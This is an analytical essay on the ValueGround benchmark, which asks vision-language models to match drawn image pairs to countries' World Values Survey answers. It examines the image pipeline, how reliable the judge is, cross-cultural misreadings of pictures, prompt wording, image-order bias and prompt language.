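In the picture task, the model sees both images together, so it can interpret a partial image by comparing it with the clearer one. Diwan and colleagues found Winoground items that also make sense only by comparison, but the models tested on Winoground scored one image and one caption at a time, so they could not compare the images. A partial image still falls short of the planner's standard that each drawing should be interpretable alone. It also leaves the model more to guess, because the picture task doesn't include the sentences that the annotators could see.

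An automatic judge, separate from the critic, screens the pairs before human reviewers inspect them. If a pair fails but looks fixable, the reviewers' comments go back to the critic for another round, and the new version has to pass the same rule. The 224 remaining questions each have one pair from each of the two generators, for 448 pairs in total.

The 224 are unlikely to be a random sample of the survey's values. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some answers are too abstract or too much about relationships to draw without unintended cues, and that the test covers only contrasts they could draw in a controlled way. So the selection probably favours values that people can act out in a scene. A model's average score might differ if the missing questions had usable pictures.

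### What the editing step adds

A simpler method is to have the planner write two prompts for the same scene and generate each image separately. Wang and colleagues compare this with a version that adds the critic and with the full process, which adds both the editor and the critic. The automatic judge, which averages the ratings of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, scored the results. The total score is the average of the four items after each is scaled from 0 to 1: (Q1/2 + Q2/2 + Q3/2 + Q4)/4.

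| Models | Version | Fit A | Fit B | Similarity | No shortcut | Total | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Planner | 1.575 | 1.483 | 1.180 | 0.815 | 0.733 | $0.110 |
| GPT | Planner, critic | 1.605 | 1.508 | 1.097 | 0.749 | 0.714 | $0.118 |
| GPT | Planner, editor, critic | 1.521 | 1.424 | 1.981 | 0.934 | 0.849 | $0.224 |
| Gemini | Planner | 1.737 | 1.667 | 0.533 | 0.821 | 0.698 | $0.142 |
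| Gemini | Planner, critic | 1.583 | 1.337 | 1.276 | 0.811 | 0.727 | $0.161 |
| Gemini | Planner, editor, critic | 1.621 | 1.533 | 1.931 | 0.913 | 0.864 | $0.219 |

The main gain is in pair similarity, which rose from 1.180 to 1.981 for GPT and from 0.533 to 1.931 for Gemini, close to the maximum of 2 in both cases. The fit of single images fell slightly, by about 0.06 for GPT and 0.12 to 0.13 for Gemini. This drop reflects the conflict between the criteria, since a generator that can draw any scene for an endpoint will express it a little better than one that has to modify an existing picture.

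Most of the improvement seems to come from editing a shared base image. Adding only the critic made GPT's pairs slightly less similar and more likely to contain shortcuts. It made Gemini's pairs more similar, but still far less similar than those from the full process, and the fit of image B dropped from 1.667 to 1.337. A critic can reject two images that don't match, but if the generator draws each one from scratch, the next two may not match either. The comparison doesn't include a version with an editor but no critic, so it doesn't show how much the critic contributes once there is a shared base image.

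The three versions of the process gave different results for the question of whether having children is a duty to society. With the planner alone, Gemini's two images differed in setting, activity and composition. Adding the critic made the images convey the meaning better but left unnecessary differences between them. The full process used the same scene for both images and changed only a few details. Even with this closer match, none of the three versions fully conveyed the idea of a duty.

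Even the full process could not replace human review. A pair needs a total of at least 0.875 to meet the acceptance rule, which is the score when one image fits partly and everything else is perfect. The average candidate scored below that with both sets of models, at 0.849 and 0.864. The scores on the last item also imply that roughly 7% of the GPT pairs and 9% of the Gemini pairs still contained a shortcut.

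The total score alone would be a poor basis for accepting pairs. Two images that fit their endpoints perfectly but match each other only partly also get 0.875, and the rule rejects them. The designers put matching the two images ahead of small improvements in how well each one fits its endpoint. This is sensible for this kind of test, because an unintended difference can lead a model to choose the same image for every country.

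The full process costs about $0.22 a pair, roughly twice as much as the planner alone for GPT and one and a half times as much for Gemini. At these prices, running all 290 candidate questions once with both sets of models would cost only about $130, not counting repairs after human review. Having people inspect the pictures probably costs more.

### How reliable are the ratings?

The automatic judge uses the same two models as the planner, editor and critic, so a misreading shared by critic and judge could go unnoticed. Gemini 3 Flash is also one of the six models tested. To check the judge, Wang and colleagues had four graduate-level annotators, two from China and two from Germany, rate 36 examples on the same four items.

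The table gives Pearson correlations, which are 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together and 0 when there is no linear relationship. The first column compares the judge with the average of the four annotators. The second compares each annotator with the average of the other three.

| Item | Judge and humans | Humans among themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of image A | 0.345 | 0.520 |
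| Fit of image B | 0.630 | 0.592 |
| Pair similarity | 0.723 | 0.562 |
| No shortcut | 0.591 | 0.367 |
| Total | 0.633 | 0.581 |

The judge's total scores matched the annotators' scores about as closely as the annotators' scores matched each other. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because its ratings average two models, which reduces some random error, and are compared with the average of four people instead of three. The sample is also only 36 examples, so the margin of error around the correlation of 0.633 runs from about 0.38 to 0.80.

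The correlation was weak for the fit of image A, at only 0.345, and the true value could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.6. There is no obvious reason why a judge should understand first answers less well than last ones, and the gap between 0.345 and 0.630 could be chance in a sample of this size. But the annotators also agreed only moderately with each other on fit, so the judge's ratings of fit deserve more caution than its ratings of similarity.

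The comparison of the three versions gives solid evidence that editing makes pairs more similar, because the increase was large and the judge agreed with people best on similarity. It is less certain that editing slightly weakens the fit of single images, because the changes were small and rely on the ratings least supported by the check against people's ratings. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rescore the pairs. The full process again did best on similarity and shortcuts, but the ranking on fit depended more on which model did the scoring.

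That version also compared decisions to accept or reject a pair, this time with three annotators. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human decision on 19 of 27 pairs (70.4%) and GPT-5-mini on 16 (59.3%), a difference of only three pairs. Even Gemini disagreed with people on about three pairs in ten, which makes it useful for screening but too unreliable to make the final selection without human review.

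The human review also has limits. According to the paper's ethical statement, the authors did the annotation and validation themselves. They knew what each pair was supposed to show, and the rating form described both endpoints in words. Someone without that information might find some of the accepted drawings harder to interpret. The test also uses the same drawings for all 13 countries, but the annotators came from only two of them, and people in Kenya or Brazil might interpret a posture or facial expression differently.

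## Can a picture stand for a survey answer?

A survey answer usually covers many situations. Someone who agrees that having children is a duty towards society, for example, is giving an opinion about people in general. A picture can only show particular people in a particular place, so the viewer has to work out the general opinion from them.

Wang and colleagues require only that viewers can tell which drawing belongs to which endpoint, but the picture task also requires a judgment about a country. A model could know which drawing represents agreement and still choose the scene it thinks is more common in that country. Gemma's answer about the Brazilian couple may be an example. The survey question is whether people believe that a wife's higher income causes problems, but the drawing shows a couple having those problems.

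### Two questions that are hard to draw

Agreeing that having children is a duty towards society means believing that people ought to have them even if they would rather not, and that they owe this to society rather than to their parents or to God. A person can like children without believing either of these things.

The obvious drawing, a couple with a baby, shows none of this. A viewer could take it to mean that families in the country are large, that people enjoy having children, that they can afford them, or that their parents pressure them to have them. A couple without a baby might be too young, unable to have children, or the parents of grown-up children who have left home. ValueGround's planner may not use such a simple contrast, but a more detailed scene has similar problems. Adding approving neighbours around the cradle would show society's involvement, but a viewer could then take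 the scene for a christening.

These misreadings are hard to detect because they can lead to the right answer. Suppose a model treats the pair as a question about family size. It picks the drawing with children for Nigeria, where birth rates are high, and the other drawing for Germany, where they are low. If most Nigerians see having children as a duty and most Germans don't, both answers are correct even though they are based only on family size. The mistake would show only in countries where birth rates are low but many people see having children as a duty, or the reverse.

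The pair of pictures about control over one's life shows a stranded boat and a boat under way. The metaphor works for anyone used to talk of steering one's own life. But the stranded sailor could also be poor, unlucky or bad at sailing, and the other sailor could be brave or just have better weather. The stranded sailor might even have freely chosen the course that stranded the boat.

The drawing also shows how much control the sailor has, while the survey measures how much control people feel they have. A model that associates a country with poverty or crisis might pick the stranded boat for it, even if people there reported having a great deal of control. The wording of the question helps, since a viewer who has just read about control will probably look for it in the boat. But the stranded boat shows misfortune as well as a lack of control, and a model can use either one to match the picture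 to a country.

### Which situations do people connect with a value?

Psychologists call a concrete example of a value a value instantiation. Recycling, for instance, can be an instantiation of protecting the environment. A picture of a value has to show a concrete example, so it matters whether people in different countries associate the same examples with that value.

In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) asked 630 people in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales, most of them students, to describe typical situations in which a value was important. Each person answered for four of 23 values, which gave roughly 30 to 40 people per value in each country.

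Even people in the same country often thought of different situations. Across all 23 values, at least half of the people who answered for a value mentioned the same situation only seven times in Brazil and seven times in Britain. This never happened in India, although the Indian answers, written in English, were often hard to interpret.

Responses generally varied more within countries than between them, but a few differences between countries were large. For protecting the environment, 62% of Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of Indians. Other differences reflected local conditions. Some Brazilians connected family security with electric fences, and some Indians connected equality with caste.

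People can recognise an example they would not have thought of themselves, just as they recognise an ostrich as a bird. Hanel and colleagues tested this by giving short written examples to 427 students in Brazil and 250 in Britain. For each example, the students chose the matching value from a list of six or answered "don't know". An example counted as correctly matched if significantly more people chose the intended value than any other answer. Brazilians correctly matched 94 of 138 examples and British participants 110 of 137, including many that people had mentioned mainly in the other country.

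The failures included travelling, which was an example of pleasure for 84% of Brazilian participants but of freedom for 75% of British participants. "Living your own life and not following the crowd" was an example of self-discipline for 84% of Brazilian participants and of freedom for 83% of British participants. This second example is close to the question about control over one's life, so the boat might also mean different things in the two countries.

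Most examples worked in both countries, which is fairly encouraging for a test that uses the same pair everywhere. But about a third failed in Brazil, even though the examples were in words and participants could choose from a list of values. It would also be hard to predict that travelling would cause problems and saving water would not, so designers need to test each picture.

### Which situations do image generators draw?

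Image generators tend to draw the same few situations for a value. De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied this with 70 value terms in *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*. They gave four generators prompts such as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person" and had each generator draw every prompt 50 times, which produced 28,000 images. A vision-language model described the people, clothing, objects, setting and action in each image. A program grouped similar descriptions into 121 recurring scenes, and a language model sorted these into 56 broader situations.

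A single scene, a man in a suit sitting at a desk in an office, made up 62.8% of the images of success.

To measure variety, De Rosa Palmini and colleagues calculated an effective number of situations. If p_1, p_2 and so on are the shares of images that show each situation, the effective number is

1 / (p_1² + p_2² + …).

Fifty images spread equally over five situations give an effective number of 5. If 46 images show one situation and the other four each show a different one, there are still five situations, but the effective number is only about 1.2.

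For 21 of the values, De Rosa Palmini and colleagues could compare the generators with the British and Indian answers that Hanel and colleagues had collected. The effective number averaged 3.46 for the generators and 15.20 for people. People connected success with sports training, exams and career advancement, among other things. For daring, 75% of the images showed mountain hiking, which made up 9% of people's answers.

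The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The human answers came from many people, each of whom had to list several situations, while each generator got the same short prompt 50 times. People also described when success is important, which is a different task from drawing a successful person. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues call the comparison an approximation. Even without a human benchmark, though, the images of success show very little variety.

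The generators can draw other situations if the prompt describes them. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues added 20 less common scenes to the prompts for the values with the least variety. The effective number of scenes rose from 3.3 to 18.7 for the generator FLUX.2, and from 3.5 to 25.0 for Qwen-Image.

This matters for ValueGround because its planner describes a scene in detail before the generator draws it. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues did not examine contrast pairs, and their results for short prompts may not carry over to such detailed ones. But the planner is also an AI model and may itself tend to repeat certain scenes. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the same settings recur in their 448 pairs.

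A stock scene is a particular problem when every country gets the same pair of drawings. Suppose a question about whether hard work brings success used one drawing of a man in a suit being promoted and another of him being passed over. A model asked about Kenya might judge how office workers fare there, although many Kenyans have never worked in an office. Giving Kenya its own pair would bring back the clues that a shared pair keeps out.

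It would be better to make several pairs for each question, with different scenes, and use all of them for every country. If a model made the same choice for Kenya in an office, on a farm and in an exam hall, its answer would be less likely to depend on the scene. ValueGround has two pairs per question, which is a start. Generating four more for each of the 224 questions would cost roughly $200, at about $0.22 a pair, although people would also have to review them.

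### Can people report values through pictures?

Even young children can report their values using pictures. The main evidence comes from the Picture-Based Value Survey for Children, which Döring, Blauensteiner and colleagues introduced in *Assessing values at an early age* (2010). It has 20 pictures, two for each of the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, security and achievement. In each picture, a character does something that expresses the value, such as helping a child who has had an accident. Children sort the pictures by how important they are in their own lives. They rate two as very important, four as important, eight as in the middle, four as not important and two as not at all important.

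Schwartz's theory arranges the ten values in a circle, in which neighbours such as conformity and security are compatible and opposites such as security and stimulation tend to conflict. The theory therefore predicts that children who rank a picture of security high should also tend to rank conformity high and stimulation low. In *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood*, Döring, Schwartz and colleagues studied 3,088 children in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand. They found the same broad structure that adults show when they answer in words. This would be unlikely if many of the children had misunderstood the pictures.

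Other researchers have compared the pictures with an established written questionnaire in a study of 167 Polish and 119 German children (*Measuring Schwartz's values in childhood*, 2012). Döring and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence that the two methods agree. In *Validation of Schwartz's Human Values Scale in Spanish Children* (2025), Álvaro, Pascual Sánchez and colleagues tested the picture survey with 411 children in Spain.

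This only partly supports ValueGround. Each picture in the children's survey has a caption, such as "to help others", so the children never have to rely on the drawing alone. The survey also doesn't need a picture for the opposite of a value, because a child who does not care about helping others can put the "to help others" picture in the lowest group. ValueGround needs a separate drawing for disagreement.

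The children's survey is more useful as an example of how to test pictures. *Measuring children's values from around the world* (Döring, 2018) describes how to adapt it to a new country. Researchers show each picture to a group of local children and ask what is happening, why the main character is doing it and what is important to that character. The children also make up a title for the picture. An adult from the same country, who knows Schwartz's theory but has never seen the pictures, then reads the children's statements and tries to reconstruct each picture and the value it represents. If the adult gets it wrong, the researchers change the picture.

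This procedure revealed a misreading in Brazil. One picture shows children from different countries holding hands and represents universalism, which includes tolerance and concern for all people. Nine Brazilian children saw friends. They thought one person was a baby and another a grandmother, and that some of the clothes were pyjamas and a bathrobe. Based on their statements, the adult was very confident that the picture showed benevolence, which is concern for people one is close to. Döring explains that the children live in a multi-ethnic society, so they did not take differences in appearance to mean that people came from different countries. The researchers added a globe to the picture.

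The original German pictures needed no changes in eight countries, including Britain, the United States and Australia. One to three pictures needed changes in Bulgaria, Ukraine, Estonia and Israel, and four to six in Turkey and Brazil. Döring concludes that the more a country differs from Germany in culture and living conditions, the more changes the pictures need. ValueGround includes both Turkey and Brazil and uses the same drawings for them as for Germany.

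| | Picture-Based Value Survey for Children | ValueGround |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 20 drawings by an illustrator | 448 pairs from image generators |
| Words shown with the pictures | a caption that names the goal | the survey question, without the endpoints |
| Who checked the meaning | values experts and children from the new country | the designers, with ratings of 36 examples by annotators from China and Germany |
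| How they checked it | children described each picture and gave it a title | annotators judged how well each picture fitted a written endpoint |
| Changes between countries | up to six pictures | none |

ValueGround's annotators had an easier task than the children because they could read the endpoints. Such a check could easily have missed the Brazilian misreading, since children holding hands fit the idea of friendship between countries once somebody suggests it.

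### When one picture looks happier

In some pairs, one drawing is more pleasant than the other. The sailor steering through the waves looks better off than the one in the stranded boat, and the people shown trusting each other look happier than those who don't. A model might respond to this difference in mood instead of the opinion each drawing represents.

If a model preferred cheerful pictures, it would tend to choose the same drawing for every country, which is easy to detect. A model that matches a drawing's mood to a country's reputation is a more serious problem. It might choose pleasant drawings for Australia and grim ones for Nigeria, and these differences could look like knowledge of local values.

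Image generators can add to the problem when they draw the absence of a value. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues found signs of hardship, such as torn clothes or ruins, in 38% of the images of a neglectful person and 21% of those of an unsuccessful person. The figure was 7.3% across all negative prompts, so these signs affect some values much more than others.

ValueGround has a rule against using emotion to separate the images, but the rule does not apply to questions about emotion or attitude. This exception is broad because the survey is full of attitude questions. A drawing can also be bleak without an unhappy face, like the one of the stranded boat. The rating form has no item for pleasantness, so a pair with one happy and one bleak drawing can get full marks.

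Researchers could measure the effect fairly easily by first asking people who don't know the survey question to rate how pleasant each drawing is. The researchers would then count how often a model chooses the more pleasant drawing, and how often it chooses the same endpoint in the text-only control. If the figures were 60% and 50%, the pictures would have moved the model ten percentage points towards the pleasant side. Researchers should calculate this separately for each country, because a pull towards pleasant drawings for Australia and grim ones for Nigeria could cancel out in the average.

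Designers could add pairs with the moods reversed, such as a contented passenger in a drifting boat, who has little control, and an exhausted captain in a storm, who may have a lot. If a model chose the captain for a country in the original pair but the passenger in the new one, mood would be a likely explanation.

### Questions that are hard to picture

ValueGround leaves out some questions because their answers are too hard to draw. Religious answers can be difficult because the same pair of pictures has to work for all 13 countries. The children's survey needed Christian, Orthodox, Jewish and Muslim versions of its picture for "to think of God". A church would suit Mexico better than Turkey, while a person praying with no sign of any particular faith might just look thoughtful or sad.

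Dropping such questions could remove subjects on which countries differ strongly, since religion is central to the contrast between traditional and secular values. Researchers could check whether this matters by running the text-only control, which needs no drawings, on the dropped questions. If models did much worse on these than on the 224 that remain, the picture task would cover an easier part of the survey. If models did about equally well on both sets, that would be reassuring about what they know, but researchers still wouldn't know how they would have handled the missing pictures.

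### Testing the pictures in each country

A good validation would give people the same information as the model. Viewers in each of the 13 countries would see both drawings and the question in their own language, but not the written endpoints. They would describe in their own words what opinion each drawing shows. Coders who had not seen the drawings would then match each description to one of the two endpoints or to neither.

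This would adapt Döring's method to contrast pairs. A matching task like the one Hanel and colleagues used would be quicker, but its list of possible answers would give viewers a hint. A separate group should see single drawings without the question and say what is happening and why. Their descriptions of the boat would show whether they first think of control, bad luck or poverty.

About 30 viewers per pair in each country would be enough to find serious misreadings. If 24 of 30 named the intended endpoints, the true share would probably be between 63% and 90%. Testing all 448 pairs in 13 countries would take about 4,400 people if each person looked at 40 pairs. Testing a random sample of 50 pairs would take about 500 people.

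Researchers could then report scores separately for the pairs that viewers in every country understood. If a model's accuracy rose on those pairs for Brazil but not for Germany, misread drawings would probably explain part of the difference between the two countries' scores.

The validation could also reveal a problem with the scoring. Suppose most Brazilian viewers interpret a pair the opposite way from its designers. A model that knows the typical Brazilian opinion and interprets the drawings as Brazilians do would be marked wrong, while a model that shares the designers' interpretation would be marked right.

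## How should the question be put to the model?

The wording of a prompt, the order of the images and the language of the question can all change a model's choice, even when the drawings stay the same. ValueGround's system prompt describes the task, and only the country's name changes. Its user prompt contains the country, the question, the two images and an instruction to answer "A or B" and then give a brief reason.

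### What each part of the prompt is for

Wang and colleagues ask the model to act as an "impartial evaluator" so that it judges a country from outside instead of giving its own opinion. But an evaluator usually decides which of two things is better, so the model might judge which drawing is better. The instruction "Predict how people in Turkey would answer" would be plainer.

The phrase "typical value orientation" is vague because "typical" could mean the average answer, the most common answer or the answer a country is known for. In the invented country where 55% of people agree but the average is nearer to "disagree strongly", the average and the majority match opposite pictures, and the prompt doesn't specify that the average determines the correct one.

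A more exact prompt would name the year of the survey and ask which picture is closer to the average answer that adults in the country gave. This would match the label, but it might not make models much more accurate. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) made a similar comparison in text, between asking for the average survey answer and asking directly how appropriate a behaviour is in a society. With all four models and all three wordings, the predicted differences between societies were smaller than the real ones.

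The system prompt also states that the two images show opposite endpoints, which helps a model use a clear drawing to interpret an unclear one. However, a model can then choose correctly even if it recognises the opinion in only one drawing. Rerunning the test without this statement would show how much it helps.

Leaving out the endpoint sentences removes more information for some questions than for others. "Do you agree that it is a duty towards society to have children?" practically implies its own answers, "agree" and "disagree". If a question doesn't name both ends of its scale, the model has to guess at least one of them from the drawings. The picture task is therefore closer to the text-only control when the question makes both ends clear, and scoring the two groups of questions separately would show whether this matters.

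Asking for a reason probably has little effect on the choice, because the model gives its letter first and a later reason can't change it. *Lost in Translation* (2026) also asks vision-language models for a reason when they judge answers, on the grounds that this improves their judgments. That benefit seems more likely when the reason comes before the choice, an order that would be easy to try with ValueGround's pictures.

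The reasons a model gives are also poor evidence of why it chose an image. In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025), models looked at a photograph of a person's face, picked an occupation for that person and explained the choice. The explanations often looked like after-the-fact justifications and may have left out visual cues that influenced the answer. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4o changed its answer and its explanation after the researchers rearranged the images.

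### Can an instruction make a model ignore something?

The longest instruction in the prompt is the "critical rule" to ignore ethnicity, clothing, scenery and similar details. It is mainly a backup for pairs whose drawings don't match perfectly.

The rule could do harm when a picture's meaning depends on people's appearance. In the question about trusting people of another nationality, clothing or facial features may be the only sign that one person is a foreigner. A model that followed the rule strictly might interpret the picture as two neighbours chatting.

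The text-only control doesn't include the rule. If a model does worse with pictures than with words, part of the difference could come from the instructions. Running the picture task without the rule would show whether it does.

Several studies have tested whether such instructions work, with mixed results:

- *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write stories about people in images. An instruction not to judge people by race, gender, age or other physical characteristics lowered its gender bias score only from 27.32 to 25.22.
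- *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used altered versions of familiar images, such as an optical illusion in which two circles that normally have the same size really are different. Telling five models to rely only on the details of the image raised their average accuracy from 17.05% to 18.92%.
- *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) had models rate properties of words, such as how easily a word brings an image to mind, while also showing them a picture. A warning that the picture might be irrelevant helped in some cases, but the gains were small and uneven.
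- *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found much larger effects. A targeted prompt reduced stereotyping in responses to images of disabled people to almost zero for nearly all the models tested.

The last result may differ because the prompt targeted what the models wrote. A model can leave a stereotype out of a description and still be influenced by it when choosing between two images. For ValueGround, the stereotype must not affect the choice itself, and we can't tell from a model's written answer whether the rule prevented that.

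A planted cue would be a better test. Researchers could add a recognisably Turkish street to one drawing in each pair and ask about Turkey. Every pair would appear twice, once with the street in the trusting drawing and once in the distrustful one. A model that ignores the street would choose the drawing with the street exactly half the time. If a model chose that drawing 70% of the time without the rule and 65% with it, the rule would have removed only a quarter of the street's influence.

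### Prediction, role play or the model's own opinion

ValueGround asks the model for a prediction about a country. A prompt could instead tell the model to answer as a person from that country or to give its own opinion. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared these framings in text, using 101 World Values Survey questions and four models. They tested 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic for Jordan and Spanish for Mexico. Seven of the countries are also in ValueGround.

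Each question had four versions. One was the question alone in the local language. The other three added a sentence, which in English was "I am from Kenya", "Answer as if you are from Kenya" or "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" With one answer per combination, this gave 4 × 4 × 13 × 101 = 21,008 answers.

Wedgwood and colleagues measured how far each answer was from the full set of survey answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. For questions with ordered answers, this is the average number of steps between the model's answer and people's answers, divided by the length of the scale. Take the invented country again, where 5%, 50%, 5% and 40% of people choose answers 1 to 4. The distance for answer 4 is

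(0.05·3 + 0.50·2 + 0.05·1 + 0.40·0)/3 = 0.40.

The distance for answer 2 is 0.30. The alignment score is the distance of the model's original answer, given in English with no country named, minus the distance of its new answer, so moving from 4 to 2 would score +0.10. This measure rewards "agree" for the invented country, while ValueGround's label would be "disagree strongly", so the two tests can favour opposite answers from the same data.

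The average alignment scores were:

| Model | Local language only | User is from the country | Answer as if from the country | Predict someone from the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for three of the four models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did better with prediction than with role play in all 13 language-country combinations, and Qwen did so in 11. Claude did about equally well in all three versions that named the country.

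The gains are moderate. For GPT-5.4, prediction reduced the average distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. However, no single answer can bring the distance to zero when people in a country disagree. In the invented country, even the best answer leaves a distance of 0.30. Prediction therefore removed more than a fifth of GPT-5.4's avoidable error.

Naming a country helped most when its values differ clearly from the model's usual answers. Jordan had the highest prediction score for three of the models, while Britain, Canada and the United States had low scores for all four. Qwen's predictions for those three countries were slightly further from the survey than its original answers. Predictions improved most on religion, while trust in institutions and views on democracy were harder to predict. GPT-5.4, for example, predicted far too much institutional trust in India and missed the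 high level in China.

Every version of the prompt ended by telling the model to choose the option that "best matches your view" if it wasn't fully sure. In the prediction version, this conflicts with the request to say how somebody else would answer, which makes the comparison less clean. The advantage of prediction might be larger with a consistent prompt.

Abels and colleagues found that wording made less difference. They tried more than a dozen instructions, including "predict", "answer as yourself" and a request to respond with gut feeling, and the effect on accuracy was modest. The best instruction described a social-science simulation in which the model adopts a person's values as its own. All the instructions named the country, so this result conflicts less than it seems to with that of Wedgwood and colleagues, who found the weakest alignment when the prompt named no country. Naming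 the country clearly matters, but the evidence that prediction is better than role play is weaker.

Prediction is still the best choice for ValueGround, because the label is a fact about survey respondents. Role play asks for one person's answer, and an otherwise typical Turkish person can trust foreigners completely. A model's own opinion isn't a claim about Turkish people, and it isn't neutral either. When Abels and colleagues asked a model to answer as a "typical human", its answers fell within the Catholic European part of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

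Neither study used pictures for the answers. ValueGround could run the same pairs with all three framings. If a model's predictions for Turkey matched its own opinions on almost every question, those predictions would be much less impressive.

### Which image comes first?

Many models tend to choose an option because of its position. Wang and colleagues therefore randomise which drawing comes first in each question, but they do not repeat the question with the order reversed. Randomising stops a preference for the first drawing from consistently raising or lowering the score, but without testing both orders, they cannot tell which answers depend on the order.

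Suppose a model answers 100 questions about Britain. For 60 of them it recognises the right drawing, and for the other 40 it just picks the first image. With random order, about half of those 40 will be right, so it scores about 80%. Another model judges every pair by its content and is right 80 times. Both get the same score, but showing every pair in both orders separates them:

| Model | Expected score, one order | Right in both orders | Right in only one | Wrong in both |
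|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises 60, picks first for 40 | 80% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Judges all by content, 80 correctly | 80% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Always picks first | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Using one order also adds random error to the scores. If the first model in the table answered 224 questions, it would choose by position on about 90 of them, and chance could easily move its score by four percentage points in either direction. Averaging over countries removes only part of this error, because all 13 countries get the same order for a given question.

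The order of the options can also produce reversals. If the sentences and the images are ordered independently of each other, a model that always picks the first option would reverse on about half the questions, even though it treats words and pictures identically.

A model whose answer changes when the options are swapped may prefer one position or may be guessing at random. Checking which position it chooses more often helps distinguish the two. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tested models as judges of written answers, found that they chose the first position in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second in 4.2%. Random errors would have made these figures about equal.

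In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested 18 models, two of which are also in ValueGround. They showed each set of images in up to six orders and checked whether the model's answer ever changed. It did on 31% of items for GPT-5.4 mini, 14% for Gemini 3 Flash and 24% on average. Stronger models generally changed their answers less, so newer ones may do better, but even the lowest rate, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 10%.

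Not all of these changes came from the order. When Paruchuri and colleagues repeated the same order six times on a set of medical questions, Gemini 3 Flash still changed its answer on 10% of items, compared with 14% when the order varied. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 3% and 10%. They ran both models at their least random setting, which ValueGround also uses for Gemini. A test in both orders therefore also needs some repeats in the same order, to measure how often answers change when the order doesn't.

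*When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) used the setting closest to ValueGround's. Models saw a request with a cultural setting, such as a family lunch in Chile, and chose the best of three or four generated images. Qwen3-VL-4B picked the first image in 49% of cases, compared with 28% for an even spread. Reordering the images changed its choice for 60% of requests. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B had almost no preference for the first image, but its choice still changed for 43% of requests. ValueGround uses a 32B model from the same family, which may be even less affected by image order, although Seo did not test it.

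Replacing the letters with neutral codes didn't help, so the 4B model was responding to the position of the images rather than to the letter A. *VisionQ* (2026) found the same for options shown as panels in one image.

An instruction is unlikely to solve the problem. Paruchuri and colleagues had two Gemini models restate the evidence in a standard form before answering. On one set of text questions, this cut the rate of changed answers from 30% to 18% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it made no difference for either model on visual mathematics problems.

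Showing both orders is more reliable and only doubles the number of picture queries. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) does this for every pair of images and marks choices that depend on the order as inconsistent. Seo's results are a reason for caution about discarding such choices. Those that changed with the order were worse than random for the 4B model but still better than random for the 8B model, so discarding them would throw away evidence of real knowledge. ValueGround could instead report average accuracy over both orders and the share of answers that changed.

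The matching check also needs to present each pair in both orders. A model that always matches the first image to the first sentence would be right about half the time, and if each pair appeared in only one order, some of those correct matches would look like successful recognition.

### The language of the prompt

ValueGround uses English for every country, although people in most of the 13 countries answered the survey in another language. For Turkey, a prompt in Turkish might bring out more of what a model learned from Turkish text, and its wording would be closer to what the respondents heard.

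The evidence suggests that naming the country in the prompt matters more than using the local language. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested ten models in 11 languages with questions from the World Values Survey and another values questionnaire. Telling a model to take a particular culture's perspective improved the match with people's answers more than using the local language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in an English prompt.

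Other results differ by task. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* found that using local languages modestly improved models' predictions of a society's norms. *CulturALL* (2026), a set of practical tasks with a cultural setting, found that accuracy was about eight percentage points lower with English translations than with the original languages. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the prompt language can significantly steer models towards a country's opinions. But in *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), where two models judged emotional reactions that depend on culture, English prompts worked best. One of the two was Gemma 3 27B, which is also in ValueGround.

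English is therefore a reasonable default for a prompt that names the country, but it may put some countries at a disadvantage. The survey questions already exist in the languages used in the interviews, so researchers could substitute those versions for the English question and keep the same drawings. They should also ask about Britain in Turkish. If switching to Turkish made a model choose the distrustful drawing for both countries, the language would have shifted its answers without helping it use knowledge of Turkey.

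### Two images or one panel

Wang and colleagues give the model two separate image files. They could instead put both drawings side by side in one file, which would let them test models that accept only one image. The choice could affect how models rank. In *RealBench* (2025), a Chinese test of understanding several images, open models built for multiple images tended to do better when the researchers combined the images into one, but closed models did not. ValueGround tests three open and three closed models, so a change of format might favour one group.

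*Benchmarking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with Explicit Visual Dependency* (2025) reports an average relative gain of 42.3% when the material is combined into one image. The combined images also included the text of the problem, so the gain may not come only from joining the pictures. One model designed for several images did 17.6% worse with the combined version.

In a joined panel, each drawing may get fewer pixels, which could hide a small difference in posture or expression, and *VisionQ* shows that position still matters. Separate images are a sensible choice for models that can handle them. Running a sample of pairs in both formats would show whether any model's low score comes from the format.

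### Refusals and unreadable answers

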